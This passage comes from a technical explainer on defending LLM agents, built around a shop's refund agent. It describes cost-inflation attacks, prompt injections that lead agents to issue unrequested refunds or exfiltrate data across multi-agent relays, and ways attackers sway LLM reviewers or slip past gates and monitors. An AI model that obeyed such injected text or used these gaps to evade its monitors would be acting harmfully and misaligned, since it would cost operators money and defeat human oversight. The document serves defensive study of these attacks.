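| Attacks that enlarge the output | 3 | $0.29 | $0.81 | 1 |
| Attacks that add calls | 3 | $0.48 | $1.07 | 2 |
| All attacks | 69 | $0.82 | $3.40 | 51 |

A typical attack session therefore cost about fifty times as much as a typical session without an attack. Nine ordinary sessions are too few to show how much legitimate work can cost, and three sessions are too few to rank the last two kinds of attack against the first. Still, $3.40 is almost seven times the shop's cap, and the attacker needed no password or access to the victim's computers to cause that spending.

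Most of the extra cost came from keeping the agent working longer. Across 24 combinations of model family and attack, the ratio of attack cost to ordinary cost correlated at 0.79 with the number of turns. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues compared attack and ordinary sessions that all took four turns and four tool calls. The attack sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the ordinary ones.

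Models often stop by themselves, but operators can't depend on this. In 11 runs of one attack on Llama-3.3-70B, at least six ended after the first model call, while another reached 2,436 times its first input. The larger model did worse in the one direct comparison within a family. For the simplest attack on the input, the median ratio was 5,778 for GPT-4o and 107 for GPT-4o-mini. This may be because a more persistent agent follows a false trail for longer. Newer models resist prompt injection better, but it is unclear how much this helps against an attack that leaves the agent's task unchanged.

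Zhou and colleagues changed only the text that a tool server shows to the agent and left its functions and final answer unchanged. Across six models, this raised the cost of a query by a factor of up to 658, and some sessions exceeded 60,000 tokens. Standard prompt filters and monitors of the agent's output rarely detected the attack.

Zhang and colleagues cite three further studies. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that tools that led an agent into loops could multiply its token use by up to 142. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2026) tested a setup close to real use, with a paid model service, and found a factor of only 6 to 7, or about 9 in the failure that used the most tokens. AgentDoS, a tool by Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), automatically searches agent programs for ways to exhaust their resources. It found 36 such vulnerabilities in 16 of 20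 open-source agents.

These factors have different baselines, so an attack at 14,293 is not necessarily twenty times worse than one at 658. Most of them are also maxima, and the most realistic setup produced the smallest result. The AgentDoS result better indicates how widespread the weakness is. It differs sharply from the finding of Hou and colleagues, reported earlier, that under 1% of agent projects contain a loop without an effective limit. Both rates can be right, because AgentDoS covers more ways of wasting resources and far fewer projects.

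### How seriously the industry takes it

In the August 2026 edition of OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), unbounded consumption rose to sixth place from tenth in 2025. A vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of the ranking and public incident records for one quarter, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection came first, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. The rise of unbounded consumption is therefore good evidence that practitioners worry more about it, but weaker evidence that attacks have become more common.

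OWASP also changed its description of the risk to focus less on overloaded services and more on attackers who trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves", a phrase Invicti quotes from the 2026 entry. In the 2025 entry, OWASP already advised operators to limit how many requests one source can send. According to Invicti, OWASP now considers request limits insufficient and has added controls on tokens and spending.

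An example from the new edition, quoted by SC Media, shows why. The cost of a turn rises from about $0.001 at the start of a conversation to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost rises steadily, the whole conversation costs about $25, and a limit of $0.50 on each call would allow all of it. The shop's cap of $0.50 on the total would take effect around the fifteenth turn.

SC Media also reports a simulation by Forcepoint, a security vendor. A research agent with no recursion limit or call budget read a poisoned source that kept supplying new topics to investigate. The agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second agent, with a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic cut-off, made one call and spent $0.02.

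These figures are illustrative. Forcepoint set both the price of $0.02 per call and the maximum of 500 calls, which multiply to $10. It also simulated the tool's lookups and said it had not yet seen this attack in the real world. The second agent's result is also less impressive than it looks, because an agent that stops after one call has done very little research.

Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher behind the simulation, points out that security teams rarely watch the bills for cloud services, and finance teams rarely review how an agent works. At the shop, a few hundred emails that each cost $0.45 would not exceed any per-request limit, and the first person to notice might be an accountant at the end of the month.

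### Four limits and what each one catches

Zhang and colleagues tested four limits that the runtime checks before it sends the next model call. They used a strict, a middle and a relaxed version of each. The middle settings were as follows:

| Limit on | Middle setting | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 input tokens per call, 50,000 per session | input that is large from the start and then grows by moderate steps |
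| Growth | 10,000 more input tokens than in the previous call, or over 2,000 more if this is also over three times the first input | heavily padded tool results, before the total is high |
| Number of calls | 5 tool-using turns in a row, 3 tool calls in one turn, 15 in total | many small steps, each of them harmless |
| Money | $0.10 per session | long outputs, which cost more per token and need not enlarge the input |

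The kettle request stays within all four limits. It uses 20,500 input tokens and three tool calls, grows by at most 1,000 tokens between calls, and costs about 5 cents. In the forty-call example, the growth limit wouldn't take effect either, because each result adds only 1,000 tokens. The limit on tool-using turns would stop that request by the sixth call, after at most 27,000 input tokens instead of 860,000. Without the turn limit, the session would pass 50,000 tokens on the ninth call. An attacker who keeps one of these quantities low usually has to raise another to cause the same expense.

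Zhang and colleagues tested the limits by replaying 41 recorded multi-turn attacks. A replay applies the limits to the token counts from an earlier session to find where they would have stopped it, without making new model calls. All three versions would have stopped all 41 attacks.

In the middle version, the growth limit stopped five of the six kinds of attack at the second or third turn. When the researchers removed it, these five continued until the fourth, fifth or sixth turn, and their cost rose from 0.8–2.4 cents to 10–15 cents. Removing any one of the other limits made no difference to the five, because the growth limit had already stopped them. Zhang and colleagues therefore constructed seven more sequences, most of which stayed below the growth limit, and together these triggered all four limits.

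The most expensive of the seven had cost $0.105 when the runtime stopped it. One of the recorded attacks had cost $0.128. Both exceeded the $0.10 limit because the runtime checked past spending and did not reserve the cost of each call in advance.

The obvious weakness of a replay is that the attacker cannot react, whereas a real one who noticed his sessions ending early would try something else. Zhang and colleagues also ran 25 live attack sessions. Their limits stopped 23 before the next model call, and the provider's own cap on message size stopped the other two. In a separate live test, the limits blocked all 10 attacks and let all 20 ordinary four-step tasks finish. These tests show that the limits work inside a running agent, but 35 attack sessions are little evidence of how the limits would fare against a determined opponent with weeks to experiment. The researchers released neither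 code nor data, citing the risk of misuse, so nobody else can yet repeat the work.

Zhang and colleagues also searched 3,830 public code repositories related to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They found signs of at least one of the four safeguards in only 71, and none had all four. This is limited evidence about how well real agents are protected, because the repositories contain tool servers and the code that carries messages to and from them, while the researchers argue that the limits belong in the agent operator's runtime.

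A runtime can also make each step cheaper by reducing T. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling old tool results: keeping them in full, deleting them, and replacing them with short summaries of the facts. Ordinary code wrote the summaries without an extra model call. In tasks where the tools padded their results, keeping everything cost 21 to 36% more on average than the alternatives. In tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with summaries completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other, while agents whose old results had been deleted completed 2 of 12 with each.

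For the shop, the runtime could reduce the courier tracking service's reply to a status and a date. This is easy when the operator knows in advance which facts matter, but much harder when an agent reads arbitrary web pages, because ordinary code cannot identify which sentence will matter five steps later.

### What fixed limits do to honest work

The same limits can stop legitimate requests. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps three times each. The middle version's limit of five tool-using turns in a row interrupted all 60 runs at the sixth turn, because counting turns does not distinguish a long legitimate task from an attack that adds calls.

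The growth limit interrupted far fewer ordinary sessions, 2 of 1,050 (0.19%). Those sessions averaged only about three turns, so the rate may be higher for long tasks. A simple ceiling of 20,000 tokens interrupted none of the 1,050 and still stopped all six kinds of attack, but it acted after about a quarter of the attack's cost instead of a twentieth. An operator with a small engineering budget might reasonably accept that delay.

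Zhang and colleagues then changed the limit on consecutive turns so that it applied only when the retained history was also growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, as expected, since the researchers had used those same workflows to design it. All 41 recorded attacks still failed when replayed, but the growth limit stopped 40 of them and the prompt-size limit stopped the other. The replay therefore hardly tested whether the relaxed rule could stop a long, slow attack by itself.

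Once the turn limit no longer stopped workflows, the $0.10 spending cap stopped 7 of the 60 before they finished.

An operator can limit spending without stopping a request. Microsoft designed TokenOps so that it can first try switching the next call to a cheaper model, shortening the prompt or repairing a broken loop. These measures make the remaining budget last longer, but a legitimate task that needs more than its cap will still run out of money.

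### More money for verified progress

A runtime can also start with a low cap and raise it as the task advances. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, each task had ten milestones. The cap began at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 after seven milestones and $0.16 after all ten. Only the runtime could confirm a milestone, by comparing the agent's results with known correct facts. Claims of progress in model or tool output had no effect on the cap.

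The test covered 24 workflows using one model, Mistral Small 4, with the other three limits switched off to isolate the effect of the cap.

| | Fixed cap of $0.10 | Cap that rises with verified progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the cap before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Tool failures | 2 | 2 |
| Mean cost | $0.099 | $0.113 |

Agents under the rising cap completed nine more tasks, for about 1.3 cents more per session. Of the 21 pairs of runs that could be compared, nine had different outcomes, and the rising cap did better in all nine. If neither policy were better, a split that one-sided would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

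The order of the runs complicates this result. Zhang and colleagues alternated which policy went first on a task. The fixed cap succeeded in 4 of 12 tasks when it went first and in 9 of 12 when it went second, while the rising cap succeeded in 11 of 12 either way. The second run was often cheaper because it could use text that the first had left in the provider's cache. So the fixed cap's success depended partly on a caching discount unrelated to the agent's work.

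This sensitivity suggests that $0.10 was very close to what the tasks cost. The median session under the rising cap cost $0.114, more than the fixed cap allowed. A fixed cap of $0.16 would presumably have let the same 22 tasks finish, but the experiment did not include one. Because the rising cap increases only with progress, an attack that achieves nothing stops at $0.10 instead of $0.16. This saving of six cents per request is modest, but it would be larger for tasks whose cost without an attack varies more.

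A second test used another model on 12 workflows. The rising cap interrupted none of them, and 9 finished. Of the other three, one failed for technical reasons, and in two the model did not complete the task. When the researchers applied a fixed $0.10 cap to recordings of the same sessions, 7 would have finished. This agrees with the main experiment, but a difference of two tasks adds little evidence.

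The method needs milestones that the runtime can check, and those in the experiment came with known answers. The shop would have to use events in its own database as milestones. It could start each request with $0.10 and release more money once the runtime finds the order, and again once it records a refund. A tracking service that sends padding can't create either event, so a request that collects only padding would stop after spending the first $0.10.

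A hostile customer is harder to exclude. Anyone who has bought something from the shop can supply a real order number and unlock the first increase. The second milestone is worse, because an email that persuades the agent to issue an undeserved refund would also raise the agent's budget. The runtime can confirm that the refund happened, but it needs a separate check to determine whether the customer was entitled to it.

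## What a compliance gate checks

A compliance gate is meant to let only compliant actions through, but calling an action "compliant" can mean that it obeys a written rule, that the user authorised it, or that it does no harm. At the shop, the user who can authorise a refund is the customer who placed the order. An action can meet one of these standards and fail another:

| Refund | Obeys the rules | Authorised | Harmless |
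|---|---|---|---|
| $120 for a coffee machine that did arrive broken, at the buyer's request | no | yes | yes |
| $40 for a kettle, at the request of a buyer who is lying about the damage | yes | yes | no |
| $40 to a customer whom the shop charged twice and who hasn't noticed | yes | no | yes |

A gate that enforces only the shop's $100 limit blocks the coffee-machine refund, which the customer deserves, and allows the payment to the liar. A gate that checks only for a customer's request also allows that payment, and it blocks the correction of the double charge, though nobody would object to correcting it.

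Hostile text often works by requesting actions that the rules allow but no one has authorised. Suppose a customer asks when her parcel will arrive, and the courier's tracking page contains an instruction to refund her order. The refund can satisfy every written rule even though she never asked for it. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it stays within its powers but uses them for the wrong person.

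### When a gate holds

Security engineers call this kind of checkpoint a reference monitor. Hempel and colleagues give the classic requirements: every action goes through it, nothing it controls can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify. The runtime must also carry out exactly the action that the gate checked. The shop could fail to meet any of these requirements.

If the agent has a script tool for tidying address lists, and the payment provider's password is stored on the same machine, the agent can write a script that pays out money directly, bypassing a gate on the refund tool. KAIROS prevents this by running the agent in a virtual machine and checking file and network operations at the machine's boundary, whether they come from a tool call or a script. This adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. A simpler solution for the shop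 is to remove the script tool and keep the password where the agent can't reach it.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit the file that contains the $100 limit, but tampering can also be indirect. If the agent can change an order's status from "in transit" to "delivered", it can make a forbidden refund permissible without changing the rule.

The last condition fails if the agent proposes to refund an order "in full". The gate looks up the order, finds a price of $40 and allows the refund. If somebody adds a $60 item before the refund tool runs, the tool pays $100. The amount paid also differs from the amount checked if the gate treats "40" as dollars and the tool treats it as pounds. The runtime should therefore set the order number, amount, currency and card before the check, and send those same values to the payment provider.

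### The shop's rule check

The part of the gate that ordinary code decides could look like this:

```
order = the record that the runtime fetches for the proposed order number

allow the refund only if
    amount > 0
    and recipient = the card that paid for the order
    and order status = "delivered"
    and amount + refunds already paid <= the smaller of $100 and the price paid
otherwise block it
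```

The $40 kettle refund passes because nothing has been refunded yet and the total would not exceed the $40 she paid. A second $40 refund fails because it would bring the total to $80. The same facts always produce the same result, however persuasive the email is.

The check doesn't verify that the order belongs to the person who wrote in. An attacker who supplies a stranger's order number can't receive the money, since it goes to the stranger's card, but he can cost the shop $40. The shop could add a line that compares the order's owner with the customer who sent the request. This would be reliable only with a login, because people can forge an email's sender address.

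A rule with correct logic can still allow a wrong refund if an attacker supplies one of the numbers it checks. For example, if a programmer takes the price paid from the agent's summary of the email instead of the order record, the customer can write that the kettle cost $95, and the gate will allow a refund of $95.

KAIROS turns this into a general test. The monitor keeps a set of all the values it has received from sources the operator trusts. Any value that steers an action, such as a recipient or a command, has to match one in the set, ignoring capitalization and spaces. Nothing the agent writes can enter the set. If a value has no match, the monitor refers the action to a reviewer. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't tell an attacker's value from an identical trusted one. At the shop, a demand for $40 would match if any trusted record contained the number 40, so the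 rule check has to compare the amount with the right field of the right order.

In some tasks, the agent has to get the decisive facts from outside content. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to pay a bill when only the bill file contains the amount and the payee. They sorted the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks hidden in tool results, by how much the user specified. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left even the choice of action to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of task. A company can often supply the missing facts itself. For bills, it could keep a list of suppliers and their bank accounts, and pay only amounts that match an order it has placed.

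### Rules that need a memory

Without the line about refunds already paid, the agent could refund the kettle ten times, each time within the limit. The runtime has to record each refund before it checks the next. If two requests about the same order run at once, both may read a refund total of zero, so the runtime needs the same kind of lock as for a shared budget.

A gate may also have to keep a record of what the agent has read. To enforce a rule against sending one customer's address to another, the runtime has to track which addresses have come up during the request.

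Sometimes the evidence that an action is harmful appears only after the agent has taken it. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an online guide tells a coding agent to install a small script that will run whenever the agent saves a version of its work. Many legitimate projects require such a script, so neither allowing nor blocking it is safe. KAIROS applies the change to a temporary copy and lets the agent continue. When the script runs and tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the transmission, and the reviewer then discards the script. The shop could likewise hold a refund until the agent has finished with the email, but only if no later step depends on the refund having gone through.

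### Progent: permissions for one task

The shop's rules are the same for every email. Progent, a system that Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built for general-purpose agents, writes a separate set of permissions for each task:

1. A language model reads the user's task and the list of tools, and writes a policy. A rule in it might allow the refund tool only for order 1042 and amounts up to $40. The model has seen no outside content at this point.
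2. Ordinary code compares every proposed tool call with the policy. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow one, and the code blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent receives an explanation and can continue with the rest of the task.
3. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the tool's result. Only if the answer is yes does it read the result and propose a new policy.
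4. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, it takes effect. Otherwise somebody has to approve it.

The runtime accepts a new policy automatically only when the current policy already allows every call the new one would allow. Hostile text may lead the model to propose wider permissions, but they can't take effect without approval. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

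This guarantee prevents permissions from growing, but it doesn't ensure that the original permissions are right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's security depends on correct and complete policies, which are hard to write by hand. Its security also depends on the approver, because hostile tool results can loosen the policy if an operator automatically approves every expansion.

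Progent assumes the task comes from an honest user, but the shop's task is a stranger's email. A model that wrote permissions from that email would be taking instructions from a possible attacker, so the shop's staff would have to write the starting policy themselves, which Progent permits. Progent's conditions also refer only to the arguments of the current call, so they can't add up earlier refunds. The runtime could lower the permitted amount after each refund, which the solver would accept as a narrowing of the policy, but the next request would again need the total from the order record.

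### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot extend

Progent lets the agent read hostile text and then restricts its actions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps that text away from the model that chooses the actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's instruction and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program that contains every step of the task.
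2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores tool results in variables, which the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs to extract something from a text, it passes the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from. Before a tool call, it checks the arguments and their origins against the operator's policies.

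*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts the last step with a sandbox, which restricts a program to certain resources. If a sandbox permits email, an injected agent can still send secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL can block the message because the contents came from a private file.

The shop's plan could be to take the order number from the email, look up the order, refund the recorded price if the email reports damage, and send a reply. A hostile line that demands a second refund has no effect because the plan contains only one. But the email still determines whether the damage condition is met, so a customer who lies about damage gets a refund. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, meaning that outside text can select among the existing steps of a plan but can't add new ones. Since the shop's refund emails all need nearly the same plan, a programmer could write it once,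 without a planning model.

The separation can break down when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. Neither the database agent nor the coordinating agent changed its plan. But the coordinator included the summary, which contained the hostile instruction, in its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's instruction and added the outside email to its plan.

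Their remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels and have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool result. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average across five models without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL alone, and in none with the separate channels. The researchers switched off the operator's policies, so these figures measure only the separation of plan and data. Shumailov co-wrote both papers, so the second is more a continuation of the original work than an outside check on it.

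### How the two designs perform

Shi and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though they approved every policy expansion automatically. The rate was 2.5% when the initial policy was never updated, and zero with human review. They excluded two attacks that try to make the agent book a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent can't stop an attack that uses only actions the task requires.

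Hempel and colleagues and *SecureClaw* (2026) report less favourable results from later tests. Each cell in this table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with no attack present.

| Defence | Hempel and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Hempel and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B | *SecureClaw* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% / 82.7% | 28.3% / 87.0% | – |
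| Progent | 11.5% / 78.2% | 5.4% / 82.1% | 3.8% / 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% / 38.0% | 0.4% / 40.4% | 0% / 29.9% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks but completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. Progent completed many more tasks but let more attacks through. Both teams were comparing these systems with one of their own. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration only once, with nobody available to approve blocked actions. The systems would probably complete more tasks if an operator had staff to approve those actions.

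Progent's results depend heavily on who writes the policy. *Bounded Agents* (2026) used hand-written policies on AgentDojo and observed no successful attacks. Shi and colleagues used a second test set, ASB, and reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9% with model-generated policies and to zero with hand-written ones. Most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. The code enforced the policies correctly, but the model had written them to allow the wrong tools.

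The attacks in these tests were fixed in advance. Ma and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each attack over six rounds, telling it only how often each version had succeeded. Against GPT-4o-mini, the rewritten attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence and in 7.7% with Progent. PIGuard, a filter that looks for hostile instructions in tool results, had stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. Rewording can defeat a filter because the filter has to recognise the attack, while a rule about who can receive a payment doesn't depend on wording. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models, agents using it completed fewer ordinary tasks than with any other defence.

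Less predictable work is harder for both designs. Hempel and colleagues cite results from AgentDyn, a test set in which the agent discovers the necessary steps as it goes. Under attack, the completion rate was 5.8% with Progent and 55.5% without a defence. They left CaMeL out because it fixes its plan before the task begins. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a gate based on CaMeL to agents that type commands into a computer's shell, and found no measurable gain in security. Its conclusion applies only to those adaptations, but a single shell command can do so many things that a rule about tool names does little to restrict the agent.

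CaMeL's restrictions seem to hinder stronger models less. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks in their security test without any defence. They warn that this doesn't make it immune, since other researchers have used adaptive attacks to break every frontier model they tested. But the result does mean that AgentDojo's standard attacks can no longer be used to measure how much security a gate adds to such a model.

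### Permission checks on their own

In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested simple defences separately on two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. In the test of tool permissions, the agent was allowed to create a support ticket, but a hostile tool result told it to send an external email instead. They measured how much more often the agent proposed the forbidden action after the hostile result than after a harmless one. Without a defence, the difference was 0.938, or 15 of 16 runs. Marking the outside text as data reduced it to 0.688, and a list of permitted tools reduced it to zero.

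That zero was easy to achieve because the defence deleted the forbidden tool's name and the attack's marker from the text before the model read it, and the test then checked the model's output for them. Alpay and Alpay excluded attackers who adapt or disguise their wording, such as one who describes the tool without naming it. They also counted proposed actions and executed none, so the result doesn't measure a gate between a proposal and its execution.

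The study is more useful for showing how narrow each check is. A filter that removed other customers' records stopped every leak of a secret, but the forbidden action still appeared in all 16 runs of the tool test. Likewise, the shop can't expect a refund rule to protect addresses.

Alpay and Alpay also give a bound for a gate that checks proposals. If the agent proposes a forbidden action with probability R, and the gate misses at most a fraction r of such proposals, a forbidden action happens with probability at most r·R. With R at 0.938 and r at 1%, the bound is about 0.9%. An attacker who can choose what the agent proposes will look for proposals that the gate misses, and for these r is 1 and the gate gives no protection.

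### Which obligations code can check

If a company could turn all its obligations into rules, it would need no reviewer. A real catalogue of controls shows how far this is possible. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in the financial industry, lists five controls in its entry FINOS's *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls*. Applied to the shop, they divide as follows:

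| Control | What code can decide | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Route all traffic through gateways | whether a call came through the gateway | – |
| Limit the rate of calls | whether a sender is over the limit | how high to set it |
| Log every layer of the system | whether a record exists | what the record means |
| Alert on unusual spending | whether spending has passed a threshold | whether the cause is an attack or a busy day |
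| Inspect prompts and responses for injection, sensitive data and policy violations | whether a reply contains a stored card number | whether a reply is misleading |

For the first four, a person can make the necessary judgements in advance or afterwards, and code can act in between. Inspecting responses is different because each new reply may need a judgement before it goes out. Suppose the agent tells the kettle customer that her 14-day return period has expired. Code can confirm the date, but if the shop's return period covers only changes of mind, and she has a separate right to a refund for broken goods, the true statement misleads her. To notice this, a reviewer has to work out what she will conclude from it. Progent doesn't cover attacks on the text an agent writes. A rule can restrict who receives the reply but can't establish that it is honest.

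Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS with and without a language model to review actions that its written policy didn't clearly permit. Without the reviewer, KAIROS refused all of those actions, and the agent completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks. With it, the agent completed 85.1%, with no measurable increase in successful attacks. The tasks were varied and the policy was general, so an organization that uses an agent for one narrow job could probably cover more of its work with rules.

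A company could also change the agent's job to suit the rules. If the agent may only choose among a dozen approved replies, with names, dates and amounts filled in from the order record, a person has already judged most of the wording. The agent can still choose the wrong reply, and customers with unusual problems will have to wait for an employee.

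## A language model as the reviewer

An LLM reviewer makes the decisions that a rule check can't, such as whether a reply would mislead the customer. The runtime sends the reviewer a proposed action in a separate model call and waits for the answer before carrying it out. The operator chooses what the reviewer sees, which answers it can give, and what the runtime does after each one.

### What the reviewer can answer

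A reviewer can allow or block an action, and many systems also let it escalate the action to a person. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), one reviewer is instructed to ask a person when an action may be reasonable but lacks a safety-critical detail, relies on authority relayed by someone else, or would have a large, irreversible effect. For example, if a customer writes that an employee promised her a refund on the phone, the shop's reviewer can't confirm the promise and should escalate.

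An agent can continue with a request after a reviewer blocks one of its actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which an LLM reviewer replaces the user who would otherwise approve each command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the runtime returns a denial to the agent as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer way. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the runtime asks the user to step in, or ends the session if no user is present. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives its limits as three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can overrule a denial, but this allows only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too.

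These limits matter because every retry gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If it missed 5% of hostile actions, and its mistakes on successive attempts were independent, an agent with three attempts would get at least one hostile action through about 14% of the time.

A reviewer can also fail to give a usable answer. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to return a decision with the relevant policy requirements and evidence. In each of three runs, the runtime could not read a decision in 117 to 124 of 160 cases, and it blocked all of those actions. It carried out only one or two of the 80 forbidden actions, but also only 10 to 13 of the 80 lawful ones. When the researchers forced the output into a fixed format, every answer became usable, and the runtime carried out 68 or 69 lawful actions and between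 zero and six forbidden ones. An operator who counts every block as a correct denial would not notice that many blocks came from unreadable output.

### What the reviewer sees

Suppose again that a customer asks when her parcel will arrive, and hostile text on the courier's tracking page leads the agent to propose a refund. A reviewer that sees only the proposed refund hasn't read the hostile text, but it can't tell that she never asked for her money back. A reviewer that sees the whole conversation can compare the refund with her email, but it also reads the tracking page. Existing systems make different choices:

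| Reviewer | User's messages | Tool calls | Tool results | Agent's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallax | no | the proposed one | no | no |
| Claude Code auto mode | yes | yes | no | no |
| Codex Auto-review | yes | relevant ones | relevant ones | visible messages, but not hidden reasoning |

Jing and colleagues built a test in which a reviewer can't tell from the operation alone whether it is allowed. Each of 50 scenarios has one operation, such as a refund, and four sets of evidence about who authorised it. Two sets make the operation lawful and two make it forbidden, for example because the customer has withdrawn her permission. A reviewer that saw only the operation would give the same answer all four times, so it would be wrong in half the cases. Two of the eight reviewers tested saw the policy and the evidence and judged all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, which screens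 for generally harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. The evidence contained no planted attacks, so the perfect scores show only that a model can make this judgement when nobody is trying to mislead it.

The operator also has to ask the reviewer the right questions. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate that asks a model questions derived from a written policy. Of 260 proposed changes to data, 101 were incorrect, but 42 of those broke none of the rules the questions checked, because the questions covered the policy and not the user's request.

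When Anthropic showed the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results as well as the user's messages and the tool calls, the reviewer became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and lets the agent's own account of events influence the reviewer more. A version that saw only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose to show the user's messages and the tool calls, so when the agent proposes to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search result or invented it.

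Earlier tool calls can reveal what a later one does. When an agent runs a script, Parallax checks the command but not the script's contents, so Fokou lists scripts written by the agent as a gap. Anthropic's reviewer has the call that created the script in its transcript and is instructed to judge what the script would do.

The Codex reviewer reads tool results, so it can check where a value came from, but it also reads whatever an attacker has put there. Attackers can write text to sway an LLM reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers misled the reviewer it describes into approving commands.

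An operator can give the reviewer more context without adding outside text. Anthropic later supplied facts that the runtime looks up itself, such as whether an upload's destination is public or private. The shop could do the same with the order record and show its refund reviewer the customer's email, the proposed refund and the record, but not the tracking page. The reviewer could then notice that an email about a delivery date doesn't ask for a refund.

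This protects the shop less well when the hostile text is in the email itself. Like Progent, Anthropic's design assumes an honest user, which the shop can't assume. The assumption also fails inside a sub-agent, where the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message and makes every task look authorised. Anthropic therefore also reviews the instruction when the main agent delegates the task.

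### Parallax: rules, classifiers, a model, a person

Parallax puts the LLM reviewer near the end of a sequence of checks:

1. Written rules allow an action, block it or send it to a later stage, depending on its type and target. Actions that no rule covers go to the next stage.
2. Two classifiers examine the action at the same time. One looks for 37 hand-written patterns, such as commands that delete whole folders. The other is a small model trained on about 16,000 examples of harmless text and prompt injections. Either can block. If the trained classifier suspects an attack but is less than 85% confident, the action goes to the LLM reviewer.
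3. A separate language model, within a daily allowance of reviews, judges the action from its type and contents alone. It must repeat a secret string in its answer. If the string is missing, the runtime blocks the action, because hostile text inside the action may have disrupted the review.
4. A person decides the cases that the model escalates. If nobody answers within five minutes, the runtime blocks the action.

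An error at any stage also leads to a block.

Fokou tested the gate without an agent, by feeding it 280 harmful tool calls as if an attacker had complete control of the agent. In preliminary tests, three real models had refused all the attacks themselves, which would have made it impossible to measure what the gate added. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the reviewer. Fokou also submitted 50 legitimate actions, such as installing software and sending email.

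| Setting | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Strictest | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

In the strictest setting, the trained classifier checks every action that reaches its stage. In the default setting, seven types of action, including writing files, sending email and making web requests, skip the classifier and go to the LLM reviewer. The classifier was trained to recognise hostile text, not harmful actions, and it often mistook ordinary file contents and emails for attacks. It caused 14 of the 18 wrongful blocks, and the LLM reviewer caused the other four.

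The LLM reviewer also made all three mistakes in the default setting. It allowed the deletion of a temporary file because the risk seemed low. It allowed a web request that sent data to an address resembling a validation service. It also allowed `env`, which it classified as read-only. That command changes nothing, but it prints a program's settings, which often include passwords.

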